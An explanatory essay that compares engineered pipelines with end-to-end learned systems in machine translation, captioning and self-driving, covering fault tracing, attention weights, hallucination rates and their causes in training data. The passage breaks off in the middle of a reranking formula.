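# What engineered AI pipelines offered that end-to-end systems gave up

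## How pipelines and end-to-end systems differ

For most of the history of machine translation, engineers built systems as pipelines, which are chains of separately made parts that each pass a defined output to the next. A pipeline for speech translation has a recogniser that transcribes what the speaker said and a text translator that works only from the transcript. An end-to-end system maps input to final output without stages fixed by its designers. *Limits of End-to-End Learning* (Glasmachers, 2017) defines the approach as gradient-based learning applied to the system as a whole, which means that a single procedure adjusts all the system's parameters to reduce the error in the final output.

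Text translation shows the difference well because researchers closely compared both designs on the same data for several years. Phrase-based translation, which assembles a sentence from a stored table of phrase pairs, was the main method until about 2016. Neural translation, in which one trained network produces the output word by word, then replaced it.

### Inside a phrase-based system

Most later systems followed the design in *Statistical Phrase-Based Translation* (Koehn, Och and Marcu, 2003). In this design, a search procedure called the decoder combines scores from three sources.

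The phrase table is a long list of source-language phrases with their possible translations and a probability for each pair. Software builds it from a large collection of sentences with human translations. It lines up the words on the two sides, collects every pair of phrases whose words line up only with each other, and counts how often each pair occurs. If the collection pairs "there is" with a German phrase 100 times, and 60 of those times the phrase is "es gibt", that row gets a probability of 0.6. The phrases need not be grammatical units. Neither "es gibt" (literally "it gives") nor "there is" is one, yet the pair is very useful. When Koehn and colleagues kept only grammatical units, the table lost over 80% of its rows and the translations got worse. Phrases of up to three words were enough for top performance, and 320,000 sentence pairs yielded about two million rows of that length.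 An engineer can open such a table, look up a phrase, and delete or add a row.

The language model gives a probability to any sequence of words in the target language. In the 2003 system, each word's probability depended on the two words before it. The model favours output that reads naturally, but has no access to the source sentence.

The reordering model, also called the distortion model, penalizes jumps between positions in the source sentence. Languages order their words differently, so some jumps are necessary, but long ones are usually mistakes.

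For a foreign sentence $f$, the system looks for the English sentence $e$ that maximises

$$p(f \mid e)\; p_{LM}(e)\; \omega^{\text{length}(e)}, \qquad p(f \mid e) = \prod_i \phi(\bar f_i \mid \bar e_i)\; d(a_i - b_{i-1}).$$

Here $\phi$ is the phrase table's probability, $p_{LM}$ is the language model's probability, and $\omega$ is a constant that discourages overly short translations. The reordering term $d$ depends on where the current source phrase starts ($a_i$) and where the previous one ended ($b_{i-1}$). Its simplest form is $\alpha^{|a_i - b_{i-1} - 1|}$, with $\alpha$ below 1, so moving straight on to the next source word carries no penalty.

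To translate the German sentence "es gibt hier ein Problem", the decoder starts with an empty translation. It picks "es gibt", writes "there is", and marks source words 1 and 2 as translated. It then skips "hier", picks "ein Problem", writes "a problem", and marks words 4 and 5. Skipping one word multiplies the translation's score by a penalty of $\alpha$. Finally, it goes back to "hier", writes "here", and marks word 3, with a penalty of $\alpha^3$. The translation is complete because all five words are marked. The decoder also tries many other phrase choices and orders, but there are far too many to explore in full, so it uses beam search, which keeps only a fixed number of the best-scoring partial translations at each stage and extends those. Koehn and colleagues found that keeping 100 was sufficient.

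The search can return a translation only if every source word has been marked. The procedure itself enforces this rule, so no one trains the system to follow it.

Later versions added parts without changing the basic design. *Unsupervised Statistical Machine Translation* (2018) lists the standard parts: four scores for every row of the phrase table, a language model, two reordering models, and separate penalties on the number of words and phrases, combined as a weighted sum of logarithms.

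### Inside a neural system

A neural system has no phrase table and no separate reordering model. It is one network, and it does one thing: predict the next word of the translation from the source sentence and the words produced so far. The probability of a whole translation $y$ of a source sentence $x$ is the product of those predictions:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}, x).$$

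Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, introduced the version that most systems of the next few years built on. One half of the network, the encoder, turns each source word into a list of numbers that also reflects the words around it. Before producing each word, the other half, the decoder, gives every source position a weight, called attention, and uses those weights to average the encoder's lists. It then uses that average and its own running state to assign a probability to every word in its vocabulary. Attention helps in translating "the man" into French, for example, because the article must be "l'" before "homme", so the right translation of "the" depends on the word after it. The trained network put weight on both words and got the article right. Nobody wrote a rule for this; the network learned to compute the weights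 in the same training as everything else.

End-to-end training can be very large in scale and simple in method. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) trained a network with 384 million parameters on 12 million sentence pairs, adjusting all the parameters together to make the correct translations more probable.

Neural systems also use beam search, adding one word at a time and using far smaller beams. Their stopping rule is different, because a neural translation is complete when the network produces a special end marker, whether or not it has covered the whole source sentence. Neural models have no explicit mechanism that enforces coverage of the source, as Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019) point out in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*.

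The decoder's rule that every source word must be covered reduced omissions but did not eliminate them, because a phrase-table entry can itself leave a word out. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) compared two German–English systems of equal overall quality on 64,379 source words, and estimated that the phrase-based system dropped 2,274 of them and the neural one 3,769.

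### Why the field switched

Most of the comparisons use BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how closely the short word sequences in a system's output match those in a human reference translation. BLEU is a rough measure, and researchers supplement it with human judgement.

Sutskever and colleagues reported the first purely neural system to clearly beat a phrase-based baseline on a large task, scoring 34.8 BLEU to 33.3 on English to French. That result combined five networks, and the best system of any kind scored 37.0. The gap was wide two years later, when *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) reported 60% fewer errors than Google's phrase-based production system, though human raters compared the translations only on isolated simple sentences. *Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation* (2017) had two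 annotators mark individual errors by type, and found that the neural system made 54% fewer errors than the phrase-based one.

The advantage of neural translation over phrase-based systems depends on having plenty of training text and on the input resembling it. Koehn and Knowles trained English–Spanish systems on increasing amounts of the same data. With about 0.4 million words, the neural system scored 1.6 and the phrase-based one 16.4. With 24 million words the neural system was slightly ahead, and with all 386 million it scored 31.1 to the phrase-based system's 28.4. Müller and colleagues later trained German–English systems on medical text. On other medical text the neural system scored higher, 61.5 to 58.4. On law, software, Koran and subtitle text both did badly, with the neural system averaging 11.7 and the phrase-based one 11.8.

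The other reason for switching was that errors in one stage of a pipeline carry into the next, most clearly in speech translation. *Speech Translation and the End-to-End Promise* (Sperber and Paulik, 2020) describes how a simple pipeline passes on only the recogniser's single best transcript, so a misheard word is translated as if the speaker had said it. The effect can be large. In *Attention-Passing Models for Robust and Data-Efficient End-to-End Speech Translation* (2019), a pipeline's translation score was 32.45 with the recogniser's transcripts, 58.15 with correct transcripts, and 25.67 when the experimenters made the transcripts worse.

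A pipeline also loses information even when every part works correctly. Sperber and Paulik give the question "will you have cheese or jam". Depending on intonation, it offers either two examples from a longer list or a choice between only two things. Japanese words these questions differently, but the English transcript is the same for both, so the translation component lacks the information to choose the right wording. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem in self-driving cars. If the perception module reports only the positions of the objects it detects, the planning module cannot infer a hidden car from the glow of its headlights on other objects, whereas a network trained as a whole might learn to.

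Phrase-based text translation has a milder form of this weakness. An error by the word-alignment software goes into the phrase table, and no later step sends a correction back.

Training a speech system end to end may not solve the problems of pipelines. Few recordings come with translations, so, as Sperber and Paulik note, most end-to-end speech systems also train on transcripts and translated text, which can bring those problems back. *Hearing to Translate* (2025) also says that recent evidence has complicated the early claims for direct systems. In *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026), an end-to-end model scored highest on the text quality of translations into English, at 0.880 on an automatic scale, compared with 0.861 and 0.852 for two pipelines. The paper takes the gap as a sign that errors pass down the pipeline. But the systems use entirely different component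 models, which could easily account for a gap of two or three hundredths.

### A difference of degree

Most real systems combine the two approaches. Researchers first used neural networks in translation as components of phrase-based systems. Sutskever and colleagues used theirs to re-rank the 1,000 best candidate translations from a phrase-based system. This raised the phrase-based system's BLEU score from 33.3 to 36.5, which was higher than the neural system's score on its own.

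Fixed parts also surround the networks. Google's 2016 system was a single network, but its beam search used a handwritten scoring formula. One term corrected for length, because a search by raw probability favours short outputs. Another, the coverage penalty, added up the attention that each source word had received and lowered a translation's score if some words had received too little. Together, the two terms raised BLEU from 30.3 to 31.4 on one test. The marks in the phrase-based decoder prevented it from outputting an incomplete translation, whereas the coverage penalty only lowered such a translation's score, so it could still be chosen.

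*Many Episode Learning in a Modular Embodied Agent via End-to-End Interaction* (Sun, Carlson and colleagues, 2022) describes a Meta AI agent that mixes the two designs differently. In a block-building world, a trained language network turns a player's command into a small program, a trained vision network finds the objects it mentions, and hand-written scripts carry out the movements. The networks do most of the difficult work, but the program has a defined form that an engineer can read.

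To tell pipelines from end-to-end systems, it seems better to ask whether a system has intermediate stages, where a person or program can read and change a partial result, than whether it is a neural network. A diagram of a network doesn't show whether it has such stages. Designers give the blocks of a network intended roles, but Glasmachers observes that nothing enforces these roles and that it is hard even to check whether a block has taken on its role.

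### Workflows and agents

The choice between pipelines and end-to-end systems has come back in software built on large language models. A workflow is a program that calls a language model in an order the programmer fixed in code. An agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a file search or an email sender, and reading the results.

Goedecke's *Build agents, not pipelines* compares pipelines and agents using a program that summarises some information and emails the summary. In the pipeline, code gathers the data, has the model summarise it, and sends the email. In the agent version, the programmer gives the model one tool for reading data and another for sending email, and lets it run until it stops. Both take the same steps on a task this small, but on a harder one the agent can fetch missing information as it works, while the pipeline must have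 the right material ready beforehand. The agent is less predictable, since it may take a few turns or several hundred.

Goedecke prefers agents for most hard problems, and thinks that companies increasingly build models specifically for them. He grants that workflows are "slightly more legible", but even when the order of steps is fixed, nobody can be sure why the model answered as it did. He also rejects the common advice that workflows are safer, because either design needs a check before the program acts on the model's output. These are a practitioner's judgements, and he gives no measurements to support them.

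An agent resembles an end-to-end system in that the model decides on the steps, after training that rewarded it largely for finishing tasks. In a workflow, the programmer decides on them and knows in advance what each partial result should look like. Unlike a neural translator, however, an agent leaves a trajectory, a full record of its messages, tool calls and results, much of it in plain text. The harness, the ordinary code around the model, can also impose limits. For example, Goedecke's email tool should be able to write only to the right address.

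### What the chains offered

Five properties of the older systems are at stake in these changes.

- Readable stages. If a speech translator sends a traveller to the wrong platform, the transcript shows whether the recogniser misheard the number or the translator garbled it.
- Faithfulness to the input, which translation researchers call adequacy: the output says what the input says, with nothing invented or dropped. Koehn and Knowles gave systems trained on medical text the German for "Look around you". The phrase-based one produced "Schaue by dich around", which is useless but plainly broken. The neural one produced the title of a medical agency's work programme for 2002. Fluent output with no basis in the input is known as hallucination.
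- Enforceable constraints. A firm may need its product name to appear in one exact form. Post and Vilar (2018), in *Fast Lexically Constrained Decoding with Dynamic Beam Allocation for Neural Machine Translation*, recall that phrase-based systems made it relatively easy to add a dictionary or force a particular word, and that neural systems made this much harder.
- Limits on the worst errors. A few lines of code can block any translated prescription in which the dose differs from the dose in the original, however confident the rest of the system is.
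- Local repair, a change that corrects one fault and its close variants and leaves other behaviour as it was. In a phrase-based system an engineer can delete the bad row from the table. A neural system has no such row, and the usual remedy is fine-tuning, which means continuing to train an already trained network on a smaller set of chosen examples. Fine-tuning changes numbers that the network uses for every other sentence as well.

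## Reading the stages of a pipeline to find a fault

Engineers often prefer pipelines because they expect faults to be easy to find. Tampuu and colleagues call this a major advantage of modular self-driving systems. If the car does something unexpected, an engineer can trace the error to its source, such as a perception module that missed an object. Tampuu and colleagues add that it can be impossible to work out why an end-to-end system misbehaved, because it has few intermediate outputs to inspect.

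Tracing a fault this way requires that a person can read the stage's output, that the later stages use it, and that the engineer can replace it with a corrected version and rerun the rest of the system.

In a simple speech-translation pipeline, a recogniser transcribes the speech and a translator receives only the transcript. Suppose a traveller asks about platform 15 and the translation says platform 50. The engineer opens the transcript and finds "50". The engineer changes it to "15", reruns the translator and gets the right platform, which confirms that the recogniser was at fault. Researchers can do the same with a whole test set. In one experiment, supplying a speech pipeline with correct transcripts greatly improved its translation score, which showed that the recogniser caused much of the error.

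The rerun matters because reading alone can point to the wrong cause. *Debugging Machine Learning Pipelines* (Lourenço, Freire and Shasha, 2020) describes a small pipeline that loads a dataset, trains a classifier and scores the result. Three logged runs scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. Only the bad run used a training method called gradient boosting, so anyone reading the log would suspect that method. But the bad run was also the only one that used version 2.0 of a software library. Gradient boosting scored 0.7 when the paper's debugging program reran it with version 1.0. The two other methods scored 0.3 and 0.1 with version 2.0, so the library version was the problem. Similarly, the step where an error shows in an agent's run may not be the step that caused it.

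### Repairing a captioning pipeline by hand

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, tested how well this kind of debugging works on a real system, which wrote captions for photographs. It had three parts:

- The word detector lists words that match the photograph, each with a confidence score. It knows only the 1,000 most common words in its training captions.
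- The language model uses those words to write the 500 likeliest captions. It has no access to the photograph.
- The reranker compares the captions with the photograph and picks the best one.

The parts pass words and sentences to each other, so people without technical training can read and correct them. The researchers hired crowdworkers and gave them 1,000 photographs. The workers first rated the system's own captions and found 57.8% satisfactory. They then corrected the output of one part. The researchers ran the later parts on the corrected output and had workers rate the new captions.

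| Part repaired | What the workers did | Satisfactory captions | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 57.8% | |
| Word detector | Added missing words and removed wrong ones | 68.0% | 18% |
| Language model | Struck out captions that were badly written or made no sense | 59.3% | 3% |
| Reranker | Chose the best of its top ten captions | 73.6% | 27% |
| All three | All of the above, in order | 86.9% | 50% |

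The designers had wrongly assumed that improving the detector would help more than improving the reranker. Although they could read every stage of the system, they learned which part to work on only when someone repaired the parts and reran it. The full set of repairs cost $1,850, far less than building three better components to see which one helps.

The gains measure how much each repair helped, which is not quite the same as how much each part contributed to the errors. Workers could remove the language model's bad captions but could not write better ones, so the 3% gain probably underestimates what a better language model would achieve. The reranker's repair had an advantage because people chose the final caption directly, and no later part could spoil their choice. But it could help only when a good caption was available, and for 19.2% of the photographs, most workers found nothing suitable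 among the top ten.

### Entanglement and non-monotonic error

One photograph in the study showed a teddy bear wearing glasses. The detector's word list wrongly included "computer", but correcting the list made the caption worse. The language model, which has no access to the photograph, gives a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses, so it generated a caption about a person instead. The reranker can choose only from the captions the language model generates.

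Improving the output of one part of a pipeline can make the output of the whole system worse, which Nushi and colleagues call non-monotonic error. This can happen when engineers have tuned a later part to compensate for the mistakes of an earlier one. If someone then fixes the earlier part, the compensation causes new errors.

The averages also suggest that correcting one stage's output can make the final captions worse. Correcting only the objects in the detector's lists raised the share of satisfactory captions to 69.1%, but correcting both objects and activities raised it to only 68.0%. Correcting activities alone lowered it from 57.8% to 57.1%. Differences this small could be chance, but the individual captions suggest a reason. When given a correct list of activities, the language model sometimes produced nonsense such as "A woman holding an office".

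Entanglement is a related problem, in which the parts depend on each other so closely that no single one is clearly at fault. Another caption in the study mentioned a blender that was not in the photograph. The detector had listed "blender" with a low score of 0.57, the language model used the word in an implausible sentence, and the reranker chose that sentence despite the word's low score. Any of the three could have prevented the error, so it makes little sense to ask which one caused it. An engineer can still find out which repairs would work by testing them separately and in combination.

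Large commercial systems have the same difficulty. In *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines*, Shankar and Parameswaran (2021) repeat a saying among engineers that "changing anything changes everything". They add that even a team that has found all the faults often does not know which to fix first, because repairs to different parts can bring very different gains.

The captioning system also had readable stages that failed one of the other two conditions. For one photograph, the detector correctly listed "horse", but the scene was unusual and none of the language model's captions described the scene. For another, the right correction was "guitar", but it had no effect on the caption because the pipeline could not pass on a word outside the 1,000 it knew.

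Engineers can test a guess about a fault in a pipeline by changing one partial result and rerunning the later stages, although the pipeline does not make faults obvious. Of the advantages lost in the move to end-to-end systems, this was the hardest to replace.

### Attention weights as word alignments

In phrase-based translation, the decoder builds each phrase of the output from one phrase of the source. It can therefore produce a word alignment with each translation, which lists which phrase came from which. If "there is" appears in the wrong place, an engineer can use the alignment to trace it to "es gibt" and to a row of the phrase table, then change that row and translate the sentence again.

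A neural system produces no such list, and the nearest thing to one is its attention weights. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) explains that researchers first developed attention partly to bring a notion of alignment back into neural translation. The weights also look like an alignment when printed as a grid, with source words along one side and output words along the other. According to *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (2017), it was by then commonly assumed that the weights were an alignment.

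Koehn and Knowles checked the assumption in six neural translation systems by measuring how often the source word with the most attention was the one that a standard alignment program had linked to the output word. The two agreed for 72.5% to 78.0% of words in five of the systems, but for only 14.9% in the German–English system. In the example they print, the attention is off by one position for every word, so a reader would match each English word with the neighbour of the right German word. The translations were still good, and the researchers knew of no intuitive explanation for the mismatch.

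Some disagreement between attention weights and traditional alignments is to be expected, because attention does more than align words. To translate a verb, a network may need to attend to the subject and object as well. The encoder also mixes context into each position, so attention to one position can bring in information from others. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, concludes that the weights are often erratic and differ significantly from traditional alignments.

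Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) explained some of the strange weights in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*. They trained a German–English translation system using the transformer, the design that most later language models use, and compared its attention with 508 sentence pairs that people had aligned by hand. For many output words, most of the attention fell on the full stop at the end of the source sentence or on the invisible marker after it. These cases made up 60.6% of the alignment errors in the network layer that aligned best.

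Attention averages lists of numbers, one for each position in the source sentence. The full stop and the end marker have little to do with the meaning of the words, and the network had learned to make their lists almost all zeros. If an output word puts most of its attention on them, the average is also close to zero, so hardly any information from the source reaches that word. The network must then rely on the words it has already written. For example, after "ladies and" it needs little from the German to produce "gentlemen".

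The researchers confirmed this by adding small random noise to the source words or the words already written and measuring how much the probability of the next word changed. When the network attended heavily to the end positions while predicting a word, the words already written strongly influenced the prediction. The network produces the surname Burtone in several pieces, and the first piece depended almost entirely on the source.

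Attention can show roughly how far an output word depends on the source, which helps in finding invented text. It is much less reliable for showing which source word an output word came from. Retraining the system can also change what attention means. Of five copies trained from different random starting points, one used the full stop where others used the end marker.

Replacement also works badly for attention. An engineer can overwrite the weights and rerun the network, but nobody knows what the correct weights are. The German–English system that Koehn and Knowles examined translated well with weights that looked wrong, so moving them to the words that seem right could easily make its translations worse.

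### Extra output heads

Builders of self-driving systems tried to get readable stages back by adding output heads, small final sections of a network that each turn its internal numbers into one kind of output. A driving network needs a head for the planned path. Its designers can add others that mark nearby cars, lane lines or traffic lights, and train all the heads together on the same internal numbers.

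The extra outputs can help explain a mistake. Tampuu and colleagues argue that if the car hits an obstacle that the object head also missed, the planner may have failed because the part of the network that both heads share lacked the information. That is a reasonable clue, but a weaker one than a transcript in a speech pipeline, because the planner doesn't have to use the object head's output.

*PARA-Drive*, by Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, describes a driving network whose perception, prediction and planning modules are trained side by side, with none depending on another's output. Engineers can switch off the perception and prediction modules while the car drives, to save time. They can also read the list of detected cars, but correcting it would not change the planned path.

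Explanations in words can have the same weakness. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Development and testing of an image transformer for explainable autonomous driving systems*, gave a network one branch that chooses among four actions, such as stopping or turning left, and another that chooses among 21 explanations, such as "Traffic light is red". Training minimises

$$L = \lambda L_A + L_E,$$

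where $L_A$ is the error in the actions, $L_E$ is the error in the explanations, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them (they used 1). The researchers hope that the explanations will let people check whether the network has learned the right causes. But each term only pushes one branch towards the labels that people gave. Nothing in the formula requires the network to stop because the light is red. It could learn to stop whenever the car in front stops, and separately learn to recognise red lights.

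Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found a gap of this kind in VAD, a well-known driving network. VAD receives camera images and measurements of the car's own motion, such as its speed, and it detects objects, maps the road and plans a path. When the researchers replaced every camera image with a blank one, the scores for object detection and mapping fell from 45.5 and 47.0 to zero, but the planned path hardly changed. Its average distance from the path a human driver had taken rose from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. A version with normal images whose planner did not receive the car's motion had a larger error, 0.72 metres.

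In the reverse test, the researchers halved the network's speed input and left the images unchanged. Object detection was as good as before, but the average error in the path rose to 3.19 metres. Someone watching the detected objects on a screen would have seen no sign of a fault.

The test exaggerates how little the images matter. In 73.9% of the data the car was driving straight ahead, where a planner can usually do well by keeping its speed and direction. The test also only compared the planned paths with recordings, and no car drove them. With blank images, the paths crossed the edge of the road more often, 3.71% of the time compared with 2.47%. In a simpler network, adding a map-drawing task cut collisions on turns from 2.25% to 0.78%, although it raised them on straight roads. So perception probably affects planning when the road is difficult. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End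 Driving Planners* (2026) concludes more broadly that closely matching recorded paths is poor evidence that a planner uses the scene at all.

Extra heads can be worth training even if the planner never uses their outputs, because the training pushes the network to represent cars and lanes accurately. The evidence is mixed. In *UniDrive-WM* (2026), removing the object detection training made planning worse. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) dropped several extra tasks because they slowed the system down and did not clearly improve its driving.

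Some companies combine a readable stage with a learned one. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system whose parts exchange learned lists of numbers but which also produces compact, readable structures such as objects and road elements. If a planner can get its information from either the numbers or the structures, an engineer who wants to rely on the structures has to test whether the planner relies on them too.

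### Making a planner use what it can read

Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Steering*, tried adding a readable stage to a finished end-to-end planner without changing the planner itself. They trained a separate model that processes images and text to write a fact sheet about each scene, with details such as the colour of the traffic light, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the distance the car can travel before it must stop. They kept this model outside the planner because a model's written reasoning may not be the real reason for what it does.

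They then connected the fact sheet to the planner in two ways. In one, they trained a network to use the facts when choosing among the planner's proposed paths, and retrained the planner's final section with the facts as an extra input. In the other, fixed rules removed any path that conflicted with a stated fact, such as one that crossed the stop line at a red light, and the planner chose from the rest.

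The learned components did no better with the facts than without them. On a set of difficult scenes, scored out of 100 for safety, progress and comfort, the path-choosing network scored 35.5 with the facts and 36.7 without them. The facts did affect its choice, which changed in more than a third of the scenes when the researchers removed them, but the path it chose agreed with the fact sheet only about half the time. Both learned components scored below the original planner's 41.2, and a better design might do more with the same facts.

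The rules raised the planner's score from 41.2 to 43.6, and an auditor could look up the cause of every change. But the cause was often wrong, and a simulator confirmed the stated fact in only 40% of the 1,221 scenes where the rules changed the path. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the facts. When the researchers switched to the planner's next-best path in the same scenes, without using any facts, the rules' advantage shrank to 2.0 points, with a margin of error that just included zero.

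Because the rules do use the facts, the researchers could also run the test that Nushi and colleagues ran on captions. They replaced the model's facts with correct ones from maps and human annotations, and the score rose to 45.6, which estimates the score with these rules and perfect facts. But when more training made the model's facts about traffic lights, stop lines and distant vehicles more accurate, though still imperfect, the gain from the rules fell from 2.4 points to 1.2.

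## Fluent output with no basis in the input

Most people who use a translation cannot read the original, so they can judge whether the translation is fluent, meaning that it reads naturally, but not whether it is faithful to the original.

Users can therefore spot errors of fluency from the output alone, but not errors of faithfulness. Anyone who knows English could see that "Schaue by dich around" was a failed translation of the German for "Look around you", but only someone who also reads German would notice that the neural system's output, the title of a work programme, had nothing to do with the sentence. Two systems can make the same number of errors but differ greatly in how many a user catches.

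### How phrase-based decoders kept to the source

The phrase-based decoder had to mark every source word before finishing, and this rule also limited what it could add. Each output phrase had to come from a phrase-table row whose source side matched words the decoder had not yet marked. The language model influenced which rows the decoder chose and their order, but it could not add phrases of its own. The translation ended when the decoder marked the last source word.

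These rules made it hard for a system to write a sentence unrelated to the input, but they did not make the translation correct. The phrase table could contain bad rows, and the decoder copied words it had no row for, such as "Schaue", straight into the output.

A neural translator has no such rules, and training alone determines how much each prediction depends on the source and how much on the words already written. Müller and colleagues describe it as a language model of the target language that also receives a representation of the source. That representation steers the output when the source resembles the training text, but when it does not, the words already written can determine the next word almost by themselves.

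One of their own systems, trained only on medical text, received a German sentence that means "But be subtle about it" and wrote "Pharmacokinetic parameters are not significantly affected in patients with renal impairment". In medical text, each of these words is likely to follow the ones before it, so after the first word or two the system needed almost nothing from the German to continue.

Another German source sentence gives Turkey's production as 1.3% of Chinese production, but the system wrote that it "is 1.3% of a Chinese hamster ovary (CHO) cell". It followed the source as far as "Chinese" and then completed a familiar phrase. Medical documents often mention these cells because drug makers grow proteins in them.

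In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) found that researchers' common description of a hallucinating network as ignoring the source is not quite right. They took 50,000 training sentences for an English–Chinese system and damaged them slightly by misspelling or capitalising words or inserting a stray word at the start. They kept 2,200 cases in which the system had translated the original sentence reasonably but gave the damaged one an unrelated translation. In one case, a few typing errors in a sentence about the group Republicans Abroad led to a Chinese sentence about administrators' right to delete comments.

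For each output word, the researchers then calculated how much of the prediction came from the source and how much from the words already written. The source's share was slightly higher in the hallucinations than in the normal translations. But in the hallucinations, most of that share came from the same few source words at nearly every step, whereas in a normal translation the influential words change as the output moves along.

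So the network was still using the source but was stuck on one part of it. A phrase-based decoder cannot get stuck in this way, because it may translate each source word only once. A detector that looks for the same patterns also worked on hallucinations from ordinary sentences, so the finding does not rest entirely on artificial damage.

### Equal scores, different errors

Müller and colleagues reported BLEU scores for two German–English systems, both trained on 1.1 million medical sentence pairs. Those scores do not show what kinds of error the systems made, so the paper's main author judged 100 randomly chosen sentences from the medical test text and 100 from each of the four other domains, without knowing which system had translated them.

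In one task, the author saw each translation beside its source and rated it adequate, partially adequate or inadequate. In another, the author saw only the translation and rated its fluency on a similar scale. A translation counted as a hallucination if it was inadequate but at least partially fluent. As a control, the author also rated human translations mixed in with the others.

| Translation | Hallucinations, medical text | Hallucinations, other domains | BLEU, medical text | BLEU, other domains |
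|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2% | 2% | | |
| Phrase-based | 1% | 4% | 58.4 | 11.8 |
| Neural | 2% | 35% | 61.5 | 11.7 |

On text outside medicine, the two systems had nearly the same BLEU score, but the neural one hallucinated almost nine times as often. BLEU may not reflect this difference because it measures the word sequences a translation shares with a human one, and a garbled sentence with a few correct words may share no more of them than a fluent sentence on the wrong subject. A team that chose by BLEU alone would have picked the neural system for its better score on medical text, without learning that it invented sentences.

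The phrase-based system also did poorly outside medicine, where 57% of its translations were rated inadequate, compared with 84% of the neural ones. But nearly all of its inadequate translations were also disfluent, so a reader would have seen that something was wrong. The contrast was sharpest on the Koran, where 2% of the phrase-based translations and 36% of the neural ones were fluent.

Training both kinds of system on all five domains raised the average BLEU score on those four to 30.1 for the phrase-based system and 35.4 for the neural one. Both had failed because the text was unfamiliar, not because it was unusually hard to translate, though they failed in different ways.

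The author made all the judgements alone, so it is unclear how far a second annotator would have agreed, especially about what counts as partially fluent. The blinding was probably imperfect too, since garbled text strongly suggests that a translation came from the phrase-based system. The author also classed 2% of the human translations as hallucinations, which suggests that any rate includes a few points of noise. These problems could not plausibly produce a gap of 31 points.

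The age of the neural system is a more serious limitation. The system was a standard transformer from before 2020, and all its training text was on one subject. Commercial translators are now trained on far more varied text, so fewer of their inputs are unfamiliar. The 35% figure is good evidence of how a neural translator fails on unfamiliar text, but not of how often current systems hallucinate in ordinary use.

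### Causes in the training data

*The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) traced hallucinations to training sentences that the network had memorised and to training pairs whose source and translation did not match.

To find memorised sentences, they trained ten networks on different random selections from 160,000 German–English pairs. They then gave each sentence $i$ the score

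$$\text{mem}(i) = \mathbb{E}[M_i \mid i \text{ in training}] - \mathbb{E}[M_i \mid i \text{ left out}],$$

where $M_i$ measures how closely a network's translation of the sentence matches the human one. A high score means that networks translate the sentence well only if they have already seen that exact sentence. Some of the top scorers were very odd, such as one that consists of the German word "mjam" four times, with "gobble" four times as its translation.

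The researchers put each of 30 common words at the start of the 100 most memorised sentences and 100 random others. This led to an unrelated translation for 51 of the memorised sentences and only 1 of the others. The contrast depends on the choice of metric $M_i$. It was 42 to 2 with BLEU, and 8 to 4 when only an exact match with the human translation counted. Presumably the network had learned the memorised sentences as wholes, and could not translate them piece by piece when they changed.

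Mismatched pairs get into training data because much of it comes from the web, where software matches sentences with their likely translations and sometimes gets them wrong. Raunak and colleagues added 21,000 mismatched pairs to the 160,000 original ones, using a different pattern of mismatches for each network, and tested every network on the same 21 German sentences. A network trained without the mismatched pairs hallucinated on none of those sentences.

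In one pattern, each of 21 English sentences was paired with 1,000 different, unrelated German sentences. The resulting network hallucinated on 9 of 21 unseen test sentences, and 8 of its outputs exactly copied an English training sentence. It translated a remark about an unpleasant situation as "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this".

In another pattern, each of the 21 German test sentences appeared 1,000 times in the training data, each time paired with a different, unrelated English sentence. For 16 of them, the network trained on this data repeated phrases such as "has been in the past" in a loop.

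None of this showed up in BLEU, the usual score. On an ordinary test set, the network trained without mismatched pairs scored 33.65, and the four trained with them scored between 33.26 and 34.03. An engineer who watched only BLEU would have had no reason to inspect the data.

Hallucinations can also become more common from one system to the next, because developers often train a new network on translations that an older one produced. Raunak and colleagues had several networks retranslate the original German training sentences, then used automatic checks to estimate how many of the results were hallucinations. The checks flagged 41 of the human translations, 120 translations by the network trained without added mismatches, and 688 by the network trained on data that repeated the same English sentences.

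### Training a network to keep more of the source

Müller and colleagues tried several remedies, and the most successful was reconstruction. The network is trained both to translate a sentence and to recover the source from its own translation. An invented translation contains too little information about the source to recover it, so this training discourages invention. The researchers first had the network recover the source from the decoder's internal numbers, an easier task that it quickly mastered. To keep it from simply storing a copy of the input in some of those numbers, they then made it work from the finished translation.

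Reconstruction reduced hallucinations outside medicine from 35% to 29%, but the translations became somewhat less fluent. With only a few hundred judged sentences, the six-point drop could be partly chance, and 29% is still seven times the phrase-based system's rate.

BLEU was again a poor guide to hallucination. The researchers also tried distillation, in which a second network learns from the first one's translations. On text outside medicine, distillation had a higher BLEU score than reconstruction, 13.1 to 12.5, but left hallucinations at 33%.

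They also had the reconstruction network produce 50 candidate translations of each sentence and choose the one with the highest value of

$$p(y \mid x)^{\lambda_1}\; p(x \mid y)^{\lambda_2}\; p(y)^{\lambda_3}.$$

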